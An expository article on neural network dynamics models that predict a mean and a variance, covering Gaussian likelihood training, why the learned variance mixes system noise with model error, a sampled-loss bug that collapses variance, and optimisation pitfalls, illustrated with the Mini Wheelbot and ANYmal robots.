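# Neural network dynamics models that predict their own variance: maximum-likelihood training and how well the variance matches real randomness

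## Dynamics models that predict a mean and a variance

A dynamics model predicts the next state of a physical system from its current state and the action a controller takes. Engineers can derive one from the laws of physics or fit one to recorded data, now usually as a neural network. Many of the networks that roboticists use for this output a mean and a variance for each number in the next state. The mean is the network's best guess, and the variance measures how far the true outcome is likely to fall from that guess. Together they define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state, and a network with these outputs is called a probabilistic network.

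Training sets the predicted variance from the size of the network's own errors, with no measurement of the true variance as a target. Because a prediction can be wrong for reasons other than randomness in the system, the predicted variance does not always represent that randomness, though robotics papers often describe it that way.

### A small robot and a model of it

The Mini Wheelbot, a unicycle robot from RWTH Aachen University, balances on one driven wheel, while a second wheel at the top speeds up or slows down to stop it from toppling sideways. *The Mini Wheelbot* (Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe, 2025) describes the robot's *state* with ten numbers: its yaw, roll and pitch angles, their rates of change, and the angle and speed of each wheel. The *action* is a pair of motor torques, one per wheel. Many times a second, the controller reads the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and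 the robot ends up in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Each such step is a *transition*.

In *The Mini Wheelbot Dataset*, Hose, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) recorded 13 million transitions and fitted a neural network to them that predicts a single next state and no variance. They then fed each prediction back in as the next input for 50 steps, which simulates half a second of motion at 100 steps per second. A trajectory simulated this way is called a *rollout*.

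With a model like that, a controller can try out actions without moving the robot. In *planning*, it simulates many candidate action sequences, applies the first action of the best one, observes where the robot actually went, and plans again from there. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. A learning algorithm can also train a *policy*, a function from states to actions, on rollouts simulated by the model instead of data from the robot. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes two further uses: improving the policy by differentiating through the model, and using rollouts to better estimate how much reward a state will lead to.

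In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) used practice data to train a driving policy for the Wheelbot. They repeatedly drove the real robot around a small track, refit the dynamics model, and trained the policy inside it on a computing cluster. The robot finished its first lap after six minutes of real driving. After eleven minutes it averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for an earlier controller, and it took fast corners in a controlled slide, which is hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

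In all of these uses, the algorithm searches for actions with high predicted reward, so it favors actions whose reward the model wrongly predicts to be high just as much as actions whose reward really is high. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this model exploitation, and it is a large part of why people want a measure of how wrong a dynamics model might be.

### What a single prediction leaves out

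Suppose the Wheelbot enters the same corner twice with the same state and torques, as far as anyone can tell from the ten numbers, but the wheel grips the first time and slips the second. A network with a single output, trained to minimize squared error, will predict something close to the average of the two outcomes, a half-slip that may never happen. Bishop made the general point in *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

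A Gaussian output does not fix that, because its mean is still the same half-slip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) says that a Gaussian is reasonable if the randomness has a single peak. The randomness at the corner has two peaks.

A Gaussian prediction gives the spread of likely outcomes as well as their mean. Suppose the model predicts that a sequence of torques will, on average, bring the robot to a point 3 cm inside the edge of the track. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1 cm, the robot crosses the edge about once in 740 tries. If it is 3 cm, the robot crosses about once in six. A model that predicts only a single position gives the same answer in both cases, so a planner that uses it has no reason to prefer the safer sequence.

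In symbols, a probabilistic network outputs a mean $\mu(s_t, a_t)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(s_t, a_t)$, and its prediction is

$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(s_t,a_t),\ \Sigma(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

In most systems $\Sigma$ is diagonal, so the network predicts one variance per state variable and cannot represent the tendency of errors in roll and yaw to occur together. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under the predicted Gaussians.

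Since $\Sigma$ is a function of state and action, the model allows for *heteroscedastic* noise, that is, a noise level that changes with the input. A constant noise level is *homoscedastic*. For the Wheelbot the heteroscedastic version seems clearly more realistic: a robot balancing on the spot is more predictable than one sliding through a corner. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, describe the real system in a similar way, as a mean plus scaled noise:

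$$s_{t+1} = \mu_t + L_t\,w_t.$$

Here $w_t$ is a new random disturbance at every step, and both the mean $\mu_t$ and the scale $L_t$ depend on where the robot is and what it is doing. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) instead fits one noise variance for each number in the state, and that variance is the same everywhere.

### Why a prediction misses

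The Wheelbot's next state can differ from the prediction because the robot, or the floor under it, behaved unpredictably. Uncertainty from randomness in the system itself, which more data would not remove, is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. Wheel slip is the standard example. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) lists it with wind gusts and uneven terrain, and Chua and colleagues also include sensor noise.

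Whether something counts as random depends on what the model takes as input. The Wheelbot's motors, for example, have a torque ripple that peaks at 20 mNm, about 4% of the maximum torque. In a model without the wheel angle as an input, this ripple would look like random noise. But most of it is a function of the motor's position. Hose and colleagues swept each motor through a full turn in 4,000 steps, stored the torque needed at each position in a table, and subtracted it, which brought the ripple below 2.5 mNm.

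A *hidden variable* is a quantity that affects the next state but is missing from the input. The floor surface is a hidden variable for the Wheelbot, because the dataset covers three surfaces and none of the ten state numbers indicates which one the robot is on. Unlike slip, which varies randomly at each step, the surface stays the same for the whole run. Hose and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the surface from sequences of accelerometer and gyroscope readings, which makes sense only if recent readings contain some information about it.

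A prediction can also be wrong because the training data did not determine what the model should be. This uncertainty, which more data would remove, is called *epistemic*. The racing experiment began with one minute of driving under the earlier controller, which reached at most 0.33 m/s, while the final policy reached 0.97 m/s. A network fitted only to that first minute would have had no data at racing speed, and many functions that fit the slow driving give very different predictions for fast driving. Driving faster and recording the results removes this uncertainty.

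The remaining case is *model inadequacy*, which is error that persists with unlimited data because the model cannot represent the true dynamics. For example, Hose and colleagues found that when the Wheelbot's equations are linearised for upright balancing, the two torques have no influence on the yaw angle. The real robot turns through gyroscopic effects that only the nonlinear equations contain, so a linear model could not learn to steer it from any amount of driving data. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) concludes that only a more expressive model removes this error. A neural network that is too small for its robot has a milder form of the same problem.

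Papers differ on whether model inadequacy counts as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* treats the mismatch between model and system as a source of epistemic uncertainty, giving the example of a car model tuned for ordinary roads and then used on ice. *Terminal Matters* (2026), which describes a planner whose network outputs a mean and a variance, lists "model mismatch" alongside true stochasticity as a source of *aleatoric* effects. A reader who takes "aleatoric" to mean "random" would draw the wrong conclusion from the second usage.

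### Checking a variance against outcomes

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated and observed uncertainty. *Coverage* is the fraction of observed outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval, such as one standard deviation either side of the mean. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) uses the usual standard that a calibrated Gaussian covers 68% of outcomes within one standard deviation and 95% within two. To check calibration for the Wheelbot, one could set aside 1,000 transitions that the network never trained on and count how many of the true pitch rates fall within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean. The count should be about 680, and a count of 300 would mean the predicted variance is much too small.

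A model can be calibrated even if its predicted variance doesn't match the system's noise, because calibration compares the variance with the model's errors, and noise is only one source of error. For example, if the robot were deterministic, the linear model would still be wrong in every turn. If it predicted a large enough variance there, its intervals could cover the right share of outcomes, and it would pass the calibration check even though the robot has no randomness.

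### From error bars to racing robots

The method of training a network to output its own variance is older than its use in robotics. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend added an output unit for the variance to an ordinary regression network and passed it through an exponential to keep the variance positive. They first tested the network on an artificial curve with Gaussian noise whose level they had set at every point. On this data, the predicted variance was close to the noise. Of the errors on 100,000 new points, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

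Nix and Weigend's other example was the recorded intensity of a laser, in which they knew the noise was tiny, just the rounding error of an 8-bit measurement. The variance the network predicted mostly showed where its own fit was poor. Coverage on new data also fell, to 63.1% and 88.0%. When they introduced the method, they stated that the predicted variance is the sum of the system's noise and the model's misfit.

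Control research took a different approach for a while. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) addressed the risk that a learner with very little data picks one plausible function and trusts it everywhere. It used a Gaussian process, which keeps a probability distribution over all the functions that fit the data, so its variance grows where data are sparse. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. However, its noise term was one constant per state variable, so the part of its variance that changed from state to state was epistemic, meaning it came from limited data. Today, the variance of a probabilistic network is usually read as mostly aleatoric, meaning it reflects randomness in the system itself.

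Gaussian processes work poorly with high-dimensional states and with the abrupt changes that occur when a robot touches something. Chua and colleagues therefore returned to neural networks in 2018 with a method called PETS. It uses a *probabilistic ensemble*, a set of separately trained probabilistic networks (five in their case) whose disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a strong algorithm that learns without a dynamics model. The paper also established a way of describing each network's variance output, which it says "models aleatoric uncertainty, otherwise known as heteroscedastic noise".

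That division of labour is still in use. The Wheelbot's racing policy was trained inside a probabilistic ensemble. Frauenknecht and colleagues use one in UPSi, a safety filter that checks a robot's next action against predicted future states and changes it if those states might break a constraint. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, predict the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D using five output heads on one shared network, each with a mean and a variance. The policy they trained inside this model then walked on the real robot.

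### Is the variance the system's noise?

These systems depend to different degrees on interpreting the predicted variance as real randomness. For UPSi, this interpretation is part of the safety argument. Frauenknecht and colleagues explicitly assume that wherever the ensemble is sufficiently certain, the predicted variance is at least as large as the true process noise and the predicted mean is unbiased. If either condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds.

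Li and colleagues write that the learned variance captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively, and they take its low value on ANYmal D as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the code that accompanies later versions of the work and found a simpler explanation for the low variance. The training loss draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the recorded state. Variance in the sample raises the expected penalty, so the loss is smallest at zero variance, however noisy the robot is.

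That case comes from a loss that is not a likelihood, so maximum-likelihood training is not to blame for it. But maximum-likelihood training can fail in the opposite direction. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network trained this way can output a high variance where it finds the data hard to fit, even though the data there contain hardly any noise. In one of the paper's dynamics datasets, the transitions that the network effectively ignored as a result were the most important physical interactions.

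A probabilistic network outputs a variance for every state and action, including those far from any recorded data. Engineers often call this variance the noise of the system. When does it match the system's actual randomness?

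## The Gaussian likelihood, its log-determinant term and what minimises it

Training moves a probabilistic network toward the variance that minimises its loss, so we need to find that minimum to know when the variance equals the system's randomness.

### From the Gaussian density to the loss

Take a state of $d$ numbers, and write $e = s_{t+1} - \mu(s_t,a_t)$ for the prediction error on one recorded transition. The predicted Gaussian gives the recorded next state the probability density

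$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma|}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e\Big).$$

The determinant $|\Sigma|$ measures how widely the Gaussian spreads. For a two-dimensional state, the ellipse one standard deviation around the mean has an area of $\pi\sqrt{|\Sigma|}$. The determinant appears in the denominator of the density because the density must integrate to one, so a wider Gaussian must have a lower peak.

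Maximum likelihood looks for the network weights that make the product of these densities, over all recorded transitions, as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Multiplying by two and dropping the constant $d\ln 2\pi$ leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n}\Big[\,e_n^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} e_n + \ln|\Sigma_n|\,\Big].$$

This is the *Gaussian negative log-likelihood*, and Chua and colleagues train PETS with exactly this form. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) keeps a factor of one half in front, which changes the value of the loss but not where its minimum is.

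The loss needs both terms. The network could bring the error term close to zero by predicting a very large variance everywhere, and it could lower the log-determinant without limit by predicting a variance close to zero. In the sum, a very large variance is penalised by the log-determinant, and a variance close to zero is penalised by the error term, provided the errors are not zero.

If $\Sigma$ is fixed at the identity matrix, the log-determinant is zero and the loss reduces to squared error. Training a network on squared error therefore amounts to fitting a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every dimension, whatever the data. Chua and colleagues warn against using this variance as an uncertainty estimate, because even with infinite data from a deterministic system, a planner would keep adding noise to its simulated trajectories "for no good reason".

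With a diagonal covariance, the determinant is the product of the variances $v_1,\dots,v_d$, and the loss for one transition becomes a sum over state dimensions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[\frac{e_i^2}{v_i} + \ln v_i\Big].$$

Most implementations have the network output $\ln v_i$ directly. That keeps the variance positive and makes the log-determinant a plain sum of network outputs.

### A worked example

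Suppose the state has two numbers, and on one transition the model misses the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. Suppose also that the predicted variances are 0.01 and 0.16, the squares of those errors. Both error terms equal 1, and the loss is

$$1 + 1 + \ln 0.01 + \ln 0.16 = 2 - 4.61 - 1.83 = -4.44.$$

A negative loss is normal, since a probability density can exceed one. If both variances are four times too small, 0.0025 and 0.04, each error term rises to 4 and the loss is $8 - 5.99 - 3.22 = -1.21$. If both are four times too large, 0.04 and 0.64, each error term falls to 0.25 and the loss is $0.5 - 3.22 - 0.45 = -3.17$. Compared with the correct variances, the small ones raise the loss by 3.23 and the large ones by only 1.27.

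The gap has a simple formula. Let $v$ be the average squared error in one dimension, and let the network predict $kv$. The average loss in that dimension is $1/k + \ln k + \ln v$, which is smallest at $k=1$. The excess over that smallest value is

$$\frac{1}{k} + \ln k - 1.$$

| Factor $k$ on the variance | Excess loss per dimension |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.70 |
| 1/4 | 1.61 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 |
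| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 |

For small $k$ the excess grows like $1/k$, and for large $k$ only like $\ln k$, so underestimating the variance by a large factor raises the loss much more than overestimating it by the same factor.

A network that predicts a single variance for several noise levels minimises its loss when that variance equals the average squared error across them. Suppose a robot balances calmly in half of the transitions, with an average squared error of 0.01, and corners hard in the other half, with an average of 0.16. The best single variance is 0.085, which is 8.5 times too large for the calm half and about half of what it should be for the other. So a network that has not yet learned where the noise changes will mostly overstate it in the calm states.

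### State changes in normalised units

Most dynamics networks predict the change in state rather than the next state itself. Chua and colleagues train theirs on $s_{t+1}-s_t$ and add the current state back. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), which plans with the same type of ensemble, writes the prediction as a Gaussian centred on the current state plus the predicted change. States change little from one step to the next, so a network trained to predict the next state could look accurate by copying its input, without modelling any dynamics. At 100 steps per second, for example, a pitch rate of 0.5 radians per second moves the Wheelbot's pitch angle by 0.005 radians.

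The switch does not affect the meaning of the variance. The current state is an input, so adding it back shifts the mean and leaves the spread alone. (Chua and colleagues also feed joint angles in as a sine and a cosine, so that a full turn brings the input back to the same values.)

Researchers also usually divide each change by its standard deviation $c_i$ over the training data. A predicted variance $v_i$ in these normalised units corresponds to $c_i^2 v_i$ in physical units. For example, if pitch changes have a standard deviation of 0.005 radians in the data and the network predicts a normalised variance of 0.04, the predicted standard deviation is 0.2 in normalised units, or 0.001 radians.

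Multiplying target dimension $i$ by a constant $c_i$ rescales the predictions that minimise the negative log-likelihood but does not otherwise change them. The error and the standard deviation scale together, so $e_i^2/v_i$ stays the same, and $\ln v_i$ shifts by the constant $2\ln c_i$. Under squared error, a wheel speed with large numerical values would dominate a roll angle with small ones. Normalising the targets still helps likelihood training at the start, because a new network typically outputs log-variances near zero, so variances near 1, and an error of 20 in raw units would give an initial error term of 400. Because of the constant shift, loss values from two papers cannot be compared unless both normalise in the same way.

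### What a full covariance adds, and what it costs

A diagonal covariance treats the errors in different state variables as independent once the state and action are given, whereas a full covariance can represent correlation between them. If the two errors in the example have a correlation of 0.8 over many transitions, the ellipse of the full covariance has 0.6 times the area of the diagonal one. The log-determinant is then lower by 1.02 and the error term still averages 2, so the average loss falls by 1.02.

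The difference is larger on single transitions. With the full-covariance model, errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give a loss of -6.35, while errors of 0.1 and -0.4, which the correlation makes unlikely, give +2.54. The diagonal model gives -4.44 in both cases.

Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression*, name robot arms with several joints as a case where assuming independent outputs can cause trouble. They also built a dataset whose two outputs look like independent Gaussians when viewed one at a time, but whose joint distribution has two peaks. Checking each state variable separately would miss this kind of dependence.

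A covariance matrix has to be *positive definite*, meaning that it assigns a positive variance to every direction, and a network that outputs the entries one by one can easily break this rule. The standard solution is to have the network output the *Cholesky factor*, a lower-triangular matrix $L$ with a positive diagonal, because $\Sigma = LL^\top$ is then always positive definite. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) does this for a Gaussian over a robot's actions, and passes the diagonal through the function $\ln(1+e^x)$ to keep it positive. The factor also makes the loss easy to compute, since the log-determinant is $2\sum_i \ln L_{ii}$ and the error term is the squared length of the vector $z$ that solves $Lz = e$, which takes one pass down the rows of $L$.

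The number of outputs is a bigger drawback. A full covariance needs $d(d-1)/2$ outputs on top of the $d$ variances, the same count that *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives for a closely related factorisation. That is 45 extra outputs for the Wheelbot's ten-number state and 990 for the 45-number state that Singh used for ANYmal D.

Training can also become unstable. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that no variant of the Cholesky factorisation trained stably, even with the variances forced to be positive. Its network predicted a Gaussian over an internal description of the task, not over a next state. Predicting a rotation and a variance along each rotated axis worked instead.

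In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) took a middle way with a full-size off-road vehicle. They trained its model with the full-covariance loss, including the log-determinant, but the covariance covers only four of the 16 numbers in the vehicle's state: the two horizontal coordinates, the heading and the forward speed. It therefore has 10 distinct entries instead of 136. The network also predicts much of the noise as independent disturbances, for instance to the forces on the vehicle. The equations of motion convert these into correlated noise in the state, because a sideways force disturbs several state variables at once. Networks with this structure beat those without it in their comparisons on recorded driving data. The predicted matrix is still not always positive definite. When it isn't, the planner ignores the uncertainty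 and uses the mean alone. They report that this is rare and mostly happens in the first few steps.

### The best variance for a given mean

The optimal variance follows from the same arithmetic. Fix the mean function $m$ at whatever training has produced, and consider one state variable at one input $x=(s,a)$. Over many transitions from $x$, the target $y$ varies around its true average $f(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If the network predicts a variance $v$ at $x$, the expected loss there is

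$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m(x))^2\big]}{v} + \ln v .$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when $v$ equals the expected squared error. The error is the sum of a random part, $y - f(x)$, and a fixed part, $f(x)-m(x)$. When it is squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because the random part averages to zero. This leaves

$$v^*(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2 .$$

The variance that minimises the loss is the conditional variance of the target plus the squared error of the predicted mean. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives this for constant noise, extends it to input-dependent noise, and concludes that the standard method "highly overestimates aleatoric uncertainty". *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty estimators, gives the same result for input-dependent noise. Zhang and colleagues add that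 papers claiming to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty had mostly reported prediction error and had not compared the predicted variance with a known noise level, which would have exposed the overestimate.

The loss cannot tell the two parts apart. At the optimum its value is $1 + \ln v^*$, which depends only on their sum. The three cases below have very different robots and the same loss:

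| Case | Noise variance | Squared error of the mean | Best variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy robot, exact mean | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | -0.39 |
| Less noisy robot, mean off by 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | -0.39 |
| Deterministic robot, mean off by 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | -0.39 |

A planner that reads 0.25 as randomness would be right about the first robot and entirely wrong about the third.

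The likelihood still penalises a wrong mean. In the second case, correcting the mean would bring the best variance down to 0.09 and the loss to -1.41. In general, removing an error $b$ in the mean lowers the loss by $\ln(1+b^2/\sigma^2)$, which is only about 0.01 when $b$ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The joint minimum over mean and variance therefore has the true mean and the true noise variance. Seitzer and colleagues make this point before showing how training can get stuck far from that minimum, partly because the gradient for the mean is divided by the predicted variance.

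The predicted variance equals the noise variance only if the predicted mean is right. A learned dynamics model can get the mean wrong for many ordinary reasons, such as too few transitions near $x$, too small a network, or training that ended early. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) is an extreme case. It trains networks as fast substitutes for simulations and assumes that the training data contain no noise, yet still fits an input-dependent variance with a reweighted form of the Gaussian likelihood. It deliberately adopts the case in the third row of the table, calling the variance aleatoric uncertainty and attributing it mainly to the model's own misspecification.

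### Where the formula needs care

The formula assumes unlimited data at every input, but real training sets are finite. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) points out that the loss then fits the variance to the *training* errors, which are smaller than the errors on new data because the mean has already adapted to the training points. For example, if the mean at one input is estimated from five transitions, their expected squared distance from that estimate is $0.8\sigma^2$, while a sixth transition's is $1.2\sigma^2$. The fitted variance is then below even the noise variance. Stopping training early would have given the paper's network an unbiased variance, but not the lowest prediction error on test data. A predicted variance can therefore be above the noise variance, because it includes the error of the mean, or below it, because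 of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues note that the standard loss implicitly assumes a noise-free input. In a dynamics dataset, sensor noise affects both inputs and targets, because every recorded state is the target of one transition and the input to the next. Suppose a robot stands still and its sensor adds independent noise of variance $r$ to each reading. The difference between two successive readings has variance $2r$. If the robot's possible positions are spread much more widely than the noise, a network trained on these data minimises the loss by predicting a variance of about $2r$, even though the robot did not move.

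The formula holds even when the noise isn't Gaussian, because the mean and variance that minimise the expected loss are those of the true distribution. Cervera and colleagues tested this on a problem with two possible outcomes, and the Gaussian model recovered the mean and variance accurately. If the Wheelbot either holds its line in a corner or slides 4 cm, with equal probability, the best Gaussian correctly has a mean and standard deviation of 2 cm, even though the Wheelbot never slides 2 cm.

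With a full covariance $\Sigma$, the optimum is the true covariance plus $bb^\top$, where $b$ is the vector of errors in the mean. If a model of a deterministic robot is consistently off by 0.1 in one variable and 0.4 in another, the optimal covariance has variances of 0.01 and 0.16 and a correlation of exactly 1. Its determinant is zero, so the loss has no lower bound. With a diagonal covariance, the minimum loss is the -4.44 from the worked example. This is one reason to be wary of a full covariance when the data come from a noise-free simulator.

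Zhang and colleagues propose a way to separate the two parts after training. They keep the trained mean and estimate the noise in each data point explicitly, constraining the estimated noise to have zero mean and unit variance before scaling. For constant noise and a large dataset, they show that the variance estimate converges to the noise variance plus the *variance* of the mean's error across the data, instead of its average square. A mean that is 0.4 too high everywhere therefore no longer inflates the estimate, but one that is 0.4 too high on half of the data and 0.4 too low on the other half inflates it as much as before. Least-squares training tends to leave errors of this second type, because it already brings the average error close to zero. The full method normalises the noise within separate segments of the data, which should help with offsets that differ between segments. They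 describe the method's estimate as biased, but closer to the true noise variance than the standard one.

### A similar-looking loss with a different minimum

The loss that Singh found in the code for Li and colleagues' robot model uses the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian, whereas the likelihood uses the squared error of the Gaussian's mean. The two are easy to confuse because both contain a mean, a variance and a squared error.

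Write the sample as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian random number. The squared error is

$$(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2 = (\mu-y)^2 + 2\sigma\varepsilon(\mu-y) + \sigma^2\varepsilon^2 .$$

On average the middle term is zero and $\varepsilon^2$ is 1, so the expected loss is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$. The variance now appears as a pure cost. There is no division by it and no logarithm of it, and the minimum is at $\sigma = 0$ for any mean and any amount of noise in the data. Applied to the worked example, the two losses rank the same predictions very differently:

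| Predicted variances | Gaussian negative log-likelihood | Expected squared error of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.16 | -4.44 | 0.34 |
| Four times smaller | -1.21 | 0.21 |
| Four times larger | -3.17 | 0.85 |
| Approaching zero | Rises without limit | 0.17 |

The mistake is hard to notice because the sampled loss trains the mean just as ordinary squared error does, so the model's predictions can be good even when its variance is meaningless.

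Singh checked whether anything else in the robot model's training objective could keep the variance from shrinking. Five of its seven terms have exactly zero gradient with respect to the variance. The other two are the sampled squared error and a term that acts on the learned limits of the variance, but the lower limit cancels out of that term. The variance output comes almost line for line from PETS, which trains it with the likelihood. Singh also looked at ten public repositories with the same type of output. Nine keep the likelihood, and the tenth has the sampled loss only as an option, so replacing the likelihood with the sampled loss seems rare.

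The derivation alone was not enough to explain why the robot model's variance was so low, because Li and colleagues' explanation, that the environment has little randomness, fits the robot data equally well. Singh therefore generated 4,000 data points with a known noise level that varied by a factor of 25 across the input range, and trained the same variance output on them under each loss, with three random seeds. Under the sampled squared error, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small and nearly constant, varying by 0.3% across the input range. Under the Gaussian likelihood, which was already in the released code as an unused option, the typical ratio of predicted to true standard deviation was 0.98.

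The test used a one-dimensional state and left out the recurrent network that feeds the variance output in the robot model. Singh argues that this made the setting more favourable to the variance than the real one, because the sampled loss is summed over 45 state dimensions in the robot model and so pushes harder there. On the robot data, the learned range of the variance shrank at a steady rate with each training iteration under the sampled loss, and widened under the likelihood. A collapsing variance of this sort mostly reflects how long training has run. (The robot's policy was not affected directly, because the reward penalty uses only the ensemble's disagreement.)

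The ratio of 0.98 makes the likelihood result look better than it is, because it describes only the overall level of the noise. Across the input range, the true standard deviation varied by a factor of 25, but the predicted one varied by a factor of only 1.02 to 3.67, depending on the seed. When Singh repeated the test with twenty seeds, the predicted noise rose detectably with the true noise in only eleven of them. Even with the correct loss, a one-dimensional input and thousands of points, the network got the average noise right but missed most of the variation, predicting too much noise where the true noise was low and too little where it was high.

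## Why maximum-likelihood training can give a wrong mean and a wrong variance

The true mean and the true noise variance minimise the Gaussian likelihood loss, but training on a finite set of transitions can end far from that minimum. Sometimes the network predicts the mean badly in part of the state space and keeps the loss low by predicting a large variance there. It can also fit the mean too closely to the training data, which shrinks the predicted variance towards zero. In both cases, the predicted variance is a poor estimate of the system's randomness.

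### How the variance scales the mean's corrections

Take one state variable on one transition, with target $y$, predicted mean $\mu$ and predicted variance $v$. Half of the loss is $\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v}+\frac12\ln v$, and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu-y}{v},\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v}=\frac{v-(y-\mu)^2}{2v^2}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ pushes the predicted variance towards the squared error. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is the one used in squared-error training, divided by the predicted variance.

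Suppose the predicted variance already equals the squared error on two transitions, and the mean is off by 0.01 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Squared-error training corrects the second 40 times as strongly as the first. Maximum-likelihood training divides each error by its variance, so the corrections are $0.01/0.0001=100$ and $0.4/0.16=2.5$. The transition the network already predicts well now gets 40 times the correction of the one it predicts badly.

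Seitzer and colleagues described how this turns into a feedback loop:

1. Early in training, the network fits some region badly, often because its internal features are still too coarse there.
2. The errors in that region are large, so the predicted variance rises to match them.
3. The high variance shrinks the corrections to the mean in that region. Where the fit is good, the variance falls and the corrections grow.
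4. The network's weights now change mostly to suit the well-fitted regions. The bad region stays bad, and its variance stays high.

The loop can occur even when the data has no noise. Dividing by the predicted variance $v$ has the same effect on the mean as sampling training transitions with probability proportional to $1/v$, so the network trains as if the hard transitions were rare.

### A sine curve after ten million updates

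In their main demonstration, Seitzer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 evenly spaced points from twelve periods of a sine curve, $y=0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The network learned the curve in about 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the Gaussian likelihood it still missed part of the curve after ten million updates.

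The network first found the best straight line and a variance that matched the errors around it. Training can easily get stuck there because the curve lies above the line as often as below it, so the corrections cancel. Something has to break this balance, such as the random choice of points in each training batch. The network then began to fit the curve at the left end, and the fit spread very slowly from there.

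A flat line through the waves has a root-mean-square error of 0.28, so the best predicted variance there is about 0.08, while the true noise variance is 0.0001. Once the network has fitted some of the waves down to the noise, points on those waves count about 800 times as much as points on the others. Seitzer and colleagues tracked this as an implied sampling probability, which for an unfitted point fell from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Treating the predicted standard deviation in the unfitted region as noise would overestimate the noise's standard deviation 28-fold.

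The failure also occurred with other random seeds. With every optimiser tested, the error stayed above 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable. Larger networks and higher learning rates helped somewhat. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) reproduced the misfit and found that longer training did not fix it.

Their second explanation is that the loss has many local minima. Suppose 100 points are scattered around 2 with standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 around 5 with standard deviation 0.1. The model can choose a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. A mean near 2, with a large variance for the second group, is a local minimum with an average loss of about 1.4 (in the units of the previous section). A mean near 5, with a large variance for the first group, is another, with a loss of about -0.2. Training that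 starts near 2 will stay there, even though the loss is lower near 5.

### Two simulated manipulation tasks

Seitzer and colleagues then tested dynamics models on two tasks. In ObjectSlide, an agent on a line has to slide an object to a target. The state is the position and velocity of the agent and the object, and the dataset has 180,000 transitions collected with a random policy. In Fetch-PickAndPlace, a simulated seven-joint robot arm lifts an object. This task has 25 state dimensions and 4 action dimensions, and its dataset has 840,000 transitions. In both tasks, the network predicts how far the object will move in one step.

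Each training loss was tested with 96 combinations of learning rate, network size and activation function, and the best combination for each was retrained with five random seeds. Likelihood training still gave a root-mean-square error of 0.0192 on ObjectSlide, compared with 0.0068 for squared-error training, and 0.00163 on Fetch-PickAndPlace, compared with 0.00103.

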